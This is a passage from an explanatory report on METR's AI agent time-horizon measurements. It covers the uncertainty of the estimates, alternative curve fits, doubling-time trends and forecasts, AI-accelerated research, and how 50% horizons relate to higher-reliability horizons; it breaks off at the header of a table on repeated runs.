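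For GPT-5 on TH1.0, the interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, about a factor of two in each direction. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI, and METR could have ended up with an easier or harder selection. But an easier selection would lengthen every agent's horizon, so comparing two agents on the same tasks is more reliable than either horizon by itself. The interval does not account for errors in the human times, a poor choice of scaffold, or a curve of the wrong shape.

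### Why the best agents have the widest intervals

In February 2026, METR first reported Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The upper end was more than three times as long as the longest task in the set. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said METR's latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked".

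To locate a 50% horizon well, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Opus 4.6 passed most of TH1.1, which has few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than about 30. Its estimate therefore depended on a handful of long tasks and on how gently the fitted curve fell across the shorter ones. If a bootstrap sample leaves out some of the long tasks that the agent failed, the curve may fall so slowly that it does not reach 50% until several days of human time. The many shorter tasks that the agent passed prevent an equally large underestimate. The upper limit was therefore 6.8 times the estimate, while the estimate was only 2.4 times the lower limit.

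Adding more long tasks makes the upper limit less uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's upper limit was 4.4 times its estimate on TH1.0 and 2.3 times on the larger TH1.1. But a few months of progress in agents can cancel this improvement. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even TH1.1 as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best agents could do almost everything in it. Cotra says it has become really hard to tell levels of ability apart in this range.

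Saturation also made the horizons more sensitive to a mistake in METR's calculations. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included regularisation, a common technique that penalises large parameter values so that a formula doesn't follow random noise too closely. Here it penalised β, which made every curve a little too shallow.

A strong agent's results come mainly from tasks shorter than its horizon. If the fitted curve matches the agent's average success on those tasks but falls too gently as tasks get longer, it reaches 50% at too long a task length and overestimates the horizon. For a weak agent, whose results come mainly from tasks longer than its horizon, a curve that is too flat underestimates the horizon. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all models.

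Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that varying the amount of regularisation hardly changed their long-run trend, but in 2026 removing the regularisation penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, and Cotra gives its new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Other reasonable curves

In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry investigated whether other parts of the calculation had effects similar to those of the mistake. He concentrated on Opus 4.6 because its time horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set.

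He found that a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole curve. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve that gives a 99.9% chance of success to a task the agent failed. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which makes the failures less improbable but also moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

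To show the effect, Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical agent is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry tried about a dozen alternatives. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, on the grounds that even people fail trivial tasks once in a hundred or two hundred attempts. Another used a single β for all agents. Others dropped the formula and took a local average of the success rates on tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

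He also tested which curves predict best. For each agent, he removed one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, predicted the agent's success on the missing family, and repeated this for every family. The version with a single β did best on both his measures of error, apparently because the data are too noisy to estimate a separate steepness for each agent. Barry's figures imply that this version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, about 30% less than METR's official estimate.

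The choice of curve matters less after a correction for errors in the human times. With that correction, four of the curves, including METR's standard one, put Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. When Barry also left out the public tasks, the range was 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, around the bottom of the official interval. He warns against taking these numbers too seriously, because the correction is very uncertain.

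Most of Barry's changes shorten the best agents' horizons, but this doesn't show that the official figures are too high, because he did not account for baseliners' failed attempts. Including those attempts lengthens horizons, as ErnestScribbler found, and would cancel much of the reduction. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of the modelling choices, as does the fact that human time is a very imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI.

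### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the TH1.1 results.

METR's formula can be written as a straight line, in which the logarithm of the odds of success equals the agent's ability minus β times the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They fitted the curve to the data, requiring only that longer tasks not become easier on average. A single curve converts human time to difficulty for all the AIs.

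Their second model adds item-response theory, which gives each task its own difficulty, above or below the average for its length. The model also accounts for two things that METR's formula doesn't include: tasks in the same family are similar, and repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome.

They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises roughly in a straight line outside that range. So a typical 20-minute task in METR's set is only slightly harder for an AI than a typical 3-minute one.

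Suppose one agent's true horizon is 4 minutes and another's is 15. Tasks of those two lengths are about equally difficult, so a small gain in ability can move the 50% point from one to the other. The second agent's success rate will be only slightly higher at every task length. Going from 1 hour to almost 4 hours is the same multiple but takes a much larger gain in ability, because four-hour tasks are a good deal harder than one-hour tasks.

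Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both models were more accurate, on all 12 measures used, than the single-β version that had done best in Barry's tests. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The different curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the new models mainly change the horizons of earlier AIs.

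METR's published chart is a better guide to ability than to task length. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the AIs' ability scores to fit METR's chart, METR's horizons matched the scores almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's formula estimates an agent's ability from its results on all the tasks, so the flat stretch has little effect on that estimate. The error comes when the formula converts ability into minutes, because it assumes the relationship between them is a straight line, and it isn't. Two early models that METR places at 4 and 15 minutes may well differ in ability by as much as the chart suggests, but neither would succeed half the time on tasks of its listed length.

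The relationship may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. If 40-hour tasks were about as difficult for AI as 200-hour tasks, a modest improvement could make the horizon jump from 40 hours to 200. If difficulty instead rose steeply after 40 hours, even a large improvement might hardly move the horizon. METR's standard formula would not reveal either pattern, because it assumes a straight line throughout.

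## Estimating the trend and projecting it forward

A measured horizon goes out of date within months, so anyone planning further ahead needs to know how fast horizons are growing. METR expresses this rate as a doubling time.

### Fitting the line

METR takes the models that had the longest measured horizon when they were released and plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date. It then fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. Every doubling covers the same distance on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that horizons double at a regular interval, called the doubling time.

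Two models are enough to show how the doubling time is calculated. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released o3 in April 2025. Their horizons of 2 seconds and 110 minutes differ by a factor of 3,300, or about 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, which is about 193 days per doubling. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend line to all their frontier models and got 207 days, or about seven months. Their figure is higher partly because o3 lies well above the line.

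The 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days, or about 19% either way, whereas the interval for a single model's horizon is often a factor of two either way. An easier selection of tasks would raise the trend line without changing its slope much. Horizons at 80% success doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

As Fithian points out, METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't make growth exponential. METR found the regular doubling in the data. But the trend line describes only the models METR has tested. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in 2026 it had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The TH1.1 chart ends in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

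| Model | Released | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | TH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | – |
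| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours | – |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | – | – | up to 27 hours |

The 27-hour figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who measured it on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of the other values come from METR's January 2026 comparison of its first two task sets. They predate the correction of the regularisation mistake, but the Opus 4.6 figure includes that correction. METR's value for o3 on TH1.0 is lower than the 110 minutes in the original paper.

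### From seven months to less than four

By early 2025 there were signs that growth had sped up. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model as far above the long-run trend line as o3 would be very unlikely if that trend still held (p = 0.006). When they left out the very short SWAA tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025, growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

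METR's own estimates have fallen too, depending on which models and tasks it includes:

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1.0 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4-fold |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1.0 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
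| Since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |

Most of the apparent speed-up comes from newer models rather than the new tasks. On the TH1.0 tasks, horizons grew 1.8 times as fast among models released since 2024 as over the whole period from 2019. Switching to the TH1.1 tasks increased the growth rate since 2024 by a further factor of about 1.2, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions and raised those of recent models. The comparison is imperfect because METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1.

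The new tasks did not change the estimated doubling time since 2019. METR could not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models, and again got 196 days. Changing recent horizons by a few tens of per cent barely affects the slope of a trend line that spans so many years. For the same reason, Thomas Kwa trusts the long-run doubling time more than estimates of the recent speed-up.

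In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, horizons grow about 10-fold in a year (2^(12/3.6)) and about 100-fold in two. With a doubling time of seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(12/7)) and about 11-fold in two.

The November figure suggests that the faster growth since 2024 has continued. It is no evidence that growth has sped up further, because it almost exactly matches METR's TH1.0 estimate for models since 2024 and is longer than the 89-day doubling time on TH1.1. However, the task sets differ, which could hide a real change in the rate.

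Comparing horizons from different task sets can be misleading. In the table, the rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine months, which looks like a return to the old rate or slower. But the 12-hour estimate comes from a nearly saturated task set and has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best horizon in February would have been about five to seven hours by the standards of TH2, depending on when the 27-hour model came out. That is near the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and close to several of Barry's alternative estimates. The two measurements are therefore compatible with fast growth, but the difference between them is weak evidence of its speed.

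### Projecting a one-month horizon

A working month is 167 hours, which is 6.2 times, or 2.6 doublings of, the 27 hours that public models reached in November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best horizon would reach a working month in a little over nine months, around September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until around the end of May 2028.

The first date assumes that whatever has driven growth since 2024 continues for most of another year. The second assumes that growth immediately drops to its average rate from 2019 to 2025. Both treat the 27 hours as accurate and assume that horizons grow exponentially at a constant rate from then on. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so even the slower calculation now gives a date slightly earlier than their range.

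An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the projected date. If the true horizon in November were 13.5 hours, reaching a one-month horizon would take one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months at the fast rate or seven at the slow one. If the measurement were ten times too high, the delay would be about a year at the fast rate and nearly two at the slow one. This is why Kwa and colleagues were willing to project several years ahead despite wide error bars on each horizon.

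The projection comes with two cautions, that the trend could change and that METR's tasks may not represent the work people want done. Someone who wants to delegate a month of an employee's ordinary work therefore can't assume the projected date applies. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real work are far shorter and growing more slowly.

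### Will growth stay exponential?

For its 2025 paper, METR compared the exponential curve with a linear and a hyperbolic one. In a linear trend, horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year. A straight line from GPT-2 to o3 would add about 18 minutes a year and put the best horizon in November 2026 at a little over two hours. In a hyperbolic trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential fitted much better than either, but METR used only models released up to March 2025, so the comparison doesn't show whether growth since then has been faster than exponential.

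METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. It rejected this as a poor fit because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. Horizons may well level off one day, but the data so far aren't enough to estimate where. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost the same whether the ceiling is at one week or ten years, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates.

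Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes even slightly less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All future doublings would then take a total of 3.6 / (1 − 0.9), or 36 months. Taken literally, this means the horizon becomes infinite in three years. That would be less absurd than it sounds if Cotra's suggestion about splitting up long projects proved right, because an infinite horizon would just mean that task length was no longer an obstacle.

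The main argument for a slowdown is about training. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that much of the faster growth came from an expansion of reinforcement learning that can't last. After a model has learned to predict large amounts of text (pretraining), reinforcement learning has it attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to success. Companies greatly expanded this stage from 2024, particularly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

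The post started from an estimate that companies increased the computing power used for training by three to four times a year, about as fast as horizons grew before 2024. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of that power, a company could increase that share tenfold without a much larger total budget. Once the share is sizeable, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. The post predicted that its rapid growth would probably last not much more than another year. Its best guess was that horizon growth would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even then, two years of doublings every 3.5 months would have left horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. A second limit comes later, because increasing total computing power at the same pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

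The areas where progress has sped up lend some support to this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up as much. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not show the same acceleration, though it had too few earlier results to rule out a change. It tests models without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

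Commenters on the forum post thought the 80% horizons also showed a slowdown. These appeared to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly when companies expanded reinforcement learning, and return to the earlier slope after o3. Opus 4.6 looked exceptionally high on the 50% chart, but its 80% horizon lay on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One commenter took this as evidence that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons. The regularisation mistake, which METR corrected a few days later, caused part of the gap between the model's two horizons, and Barry's alternative curves narrow it further.

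The predicted slowdown had not shown up in METR's figures by November 2026, when the doubling time was still 3.6 months. The post forecast a full return to the old rate in 2027, so it could still prove right. But there is now also evidence that pretraining has been improving faster, which doesn't fit an explanation based on reinforcement learning alone and suggests that companies have found another source of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss data from OpenAI on 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured how well each model, before any further training, predicted unseen text from the company's own code. The error measure, log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. There is no known way to convert that into a change in doubling time,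 and the later slope covers less than a year.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If agents make AI researchers more productive, better agents arrive sooner and raise productivity again. Growth could then be faster than exponential even if computing power grew at a constant rate. For years this argument was mostly theoretical. The most direct evidence on it is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had access to internal information.

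Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI is probably responsible for most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it from increasing. ("RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building better AI.)

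METR's published measure of progress was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The index and the time horizon need not speed up together. Horizons were already doubling every three to four months in the period used for comparison, so if they had sped up as much as the index, they would now double every six to eight weeks. METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, about twice as long. This may be because the update covers public models, or because a line fitted over a longer period hides a recent change. Either way, it would be a mistake to halve the 3.6 months based on the Anthropic assessment.

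Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) The calculation has three steps:

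1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and that output depends on the square root of each. With the same computing power, making output two to three times as large takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
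3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing boost just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary boost at roughly tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends on simple assumptions and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. In the same calculation, even an enormous increase in labour would speed up progress only a little if experiments need much more computing power than Cotra assumes. And if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, growing help from AI might only sustain the present rate of progress.

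### How past forecasts have fared

People who extended the long-run trend have mostly predicted too little progress. Doubling o3's 110-minute horizon from April 2025 every 207 days gives about 13 hours by November 2026. METR measured about twice that on harder tasks. But people who expected a sudden jump have sometimes predicted too much. Before mid-2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, possibly to an eight-hour horizon by August. The longest horizon measured that month was GPT-5's, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite much larger training runs.

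On 14 January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth seemed to have sped up. Cotra gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. A later estimate put the horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. In March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the best horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

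The November evidence favors the original forecast. The 27-hour horizon on TH2 is close to that forecast's median and within its range, while 100 hours is another 1.9 doublings away, or about seven months at the current rate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like those in TH1.1, and a model with a 27-hour horizon on TH2 might have a longer one on those. TH1.1 could no longer measure such long horizons, and Cotra doubted that METR would manage to write tasks that could. Still, the episode is a good reason not to change a forecast fourfold because of one estimate with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

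The most closely watched forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The scenario came with a faster-than-exponential curve for time horizons, and models soon fell behind it. In August 2025 a commenter under tdo's post noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, whereas GPT-5's was 25 minutes. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was still well short of four hours. Another commenter pointed out that models were also behind the group's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, scoring 75% when the forecast had them about to reach 85%.

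By August 2026 the group's forecasts were later than the scenario's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term roughly means AI that an AI company would rather rely on entirely for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

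METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although horizons had earlier fallen behind the scenario's curve. Lifland and colleagues then projected forward in several ways. A linear extrapolation of AI systems' research judgment gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027.

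These methods differ in their details, but several depend on the same company's data, and readers can't see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. The group's own model had not predicted such a large speed-up either. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of one by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but could not reach a strong conclusion.

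## From a 50% horizon to the reliability a delegator needs

For most work, an agent that fails half the time is too unreliable. When the user in the earlier example left an agent twenty two-hour tasks overnight, about ten had failed by morning, and the user had to check all twenty to find them. With an 80% success rate, about four would fail, and with a 99% rate, one would fail roughly every five nights. The odds are worse when a job needs several tasks to succeed. If it needs three, and each independently succeeds half the time, the job succeeds one time in eight.

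Some tasks are worth delegating even at a 50% success rate, such as a bug fix that a test immediately confirms or rejects. Others need much higher reliability, because an unnoticed failure can do more harm than a success would do good. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that METR chose 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate robustly, and that useful work may need 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%. Converting the published 50% horizon to a horizon at one of these higher rates requires assumptions about how agents fail.

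### The gap between 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of their paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. Among more recent models on TH1.1, the gap ranges from about four to ten:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
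| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a slightly shorter 80% horizon, so on these figures a user who needs 80% reliability has no reason to prefer Opus 4.6. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on TH2. If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is also between four and ten there, the matching 80% horizon is about three to seven hours.

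The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same speed, so the gap between them can also be expressed as a delay. The 80% horizon must double twice to reach a 50% horizon four times as long. Using the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, Ord concluded that in 14 months agents would do at 80% reliability what they could then do at 50%. With the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is a little over seven months, or about a year if the 50% horizon is ten times as long.

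Barry's March 2026 note for METR explains that mistakes in the human times make 80% horizons too short. If METR lists a four-hour task as a one-hour task, an agent that fails it looks unreliable at one-hour tasks. Barry guesses that correcting for this would lengthen 80% horizons by about 20%, but could not rule out anything from no change to 50%. With the correction, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon ranges from 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 30 minutes across five different curves, so the choice of curve matters fairly little at 80%, at least for this model.

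Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. This is more troublesome, because a small improvement can move an agent's 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other. Most leading models from late 2024 to mid-2025 had 80% horizons within it. The latest models have longer 80% horizons, but their 90% and 99% horizons may well fall in or below that range.

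### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks. An agent would have to pass 300 unrelated tasks without a failure before anyone could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time (0.99^300 is about 0.05). TH1.1 has only 228 tasks, spread across all lengths.

The extra tasks would also have to be very short, because agents succeed 99% of the time only on short tasks. Short tasks are harder to design, and reliable human times for them are harder to get. Broken tasks would also distort the results more. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent scores 99%, and an agent that fails one working task in a hundred appears to fail about twice as often as it does.

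METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That gives a delegator an idea of how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but not how long it is.

### A half-life for agents

Ord proposed a simple way, based on survival analysis, to convert the time horizon at one success rate into the horizon at another. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of a task, given none so far. The minutes are human time, so the agent's speed doesn't matter. Ord assumed the hazard rate is constant throughout a task.

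An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If its 50% horizon is h, it has a one-in-two chance of completing a task of length h, a one-in-four chance at 2h and a one-in-eight chance at 3h. Its chance of completing a task of length t is p = 0.5^(t/h), so its horizon at success rate p is:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close to the measured 15 minutes given the noise in the data.

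The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing it twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps in which any one failure makes the whole task fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes. In that case, the chance of success doesn't depend on how the task is divided. A 60-minute task is as likely to succeed as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones. If this is right, splitting a task helps only when someone checks the pieces along the way and has the bad ones redone.

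GPT-5 shows how much the choice of model matters. Starting from its 137-minute horizon on TH1.0, METR's curve (with β about 0.81) and a constant hazard rate give the following horizons:

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |

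The two models' horizons differ by less than a factor of two at 80%, by a factor of four at 99% and by a factor of seven at 99.9%. METR has plenty of tasks that take around 25 minutes, but both 99% values fall in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. A 99% horizon is therefore mostly an extrapolation that depends on the shape of a curve researchers fitted to longer tasks, on which the agent failed far more often.

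*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes another model that fits about as well. The Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to chess ratings, gives every player a score, and a player with score a beats a player with score b with probability a/(a + b). If the agent's score is its 50% horizon h and the task's score is its length t, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β equal to 1. This model treats a longer task as a stronger opponent, whereas Ord treats it as a longer series of equally hard steps. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 137 minutes, it would give a 99% horizon of 137/99 minutes, or about 83 seconds.

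### Does the hazard rate fall during a task?

A constant hazard rate did not fit human performance well even in 2025. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If their hazard rate had been constant, with a half-life of 1.5 hours, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives, but 12 hours contain eight.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

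In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate for agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, the next simplest curve in survival analysis:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the overall scale, and k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the agent has a half-life. If k is less than 1, the rate falls, and if k is more than 1, it rises. For agents, k was mostly around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, so the progress came from a lower hazard rate at every stage of a task. For people, k was about 0.37. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

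If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes gives horizons of 21 minutes at an 80% success rate, 6 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, or slightly better, but in the fits that Ord compared, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of METR's. Ord considered the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

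A falling hazard rate would also be a reason to let an agent continue once it was several hours into a task, because it would be less likely to go wrong in the next hour than an agent that had just started. But METR's curve compares agents' success on different tasks of different lengths, not at different points within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a comparison cannot show that the hazard rate falls.

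Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its half-life is eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, so the hazard rate is constant within every task. The agent's average success rate is 71% on one-hour tasks, 55% on two-hour tasks, 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Someone who read these numbers as a single survival curve would conclude that the agent has a 29% chance of failing in the first hour and a 23% chance in the second, but only about 10% an hour between the fourth and the eighth. The hazard rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

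Zhao shows that this can happen with METR's curve whenever β is 1 or less, which means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Such a curve is equally compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, provided the tasks differ in difficulty by the right amount. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate but varied the rate between tasks, and the Weibull fit gave k = 0.53, lower than the typical value for agents. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 essay. The fits that changed Ord's mind therefore don't show that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on.

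### What repeated runs show

Repeated runs of the same task provide information that the curve lacks. Near GPT-5's horizon, only about a third of the tasks had mixed results. GPT-5 succeeded every time on half of the rest and failed every time on the other half. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, nearly all the tasks would have had mixed results.

This pattern greatly reduces the value of retrying. Suppose that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task in the mixed third, and that those runs are independent. The success rates would then be as follows:

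| Number of runs | At least one succeeds | Same, if every task were a coin flip | All succeed | Same, if every task were a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
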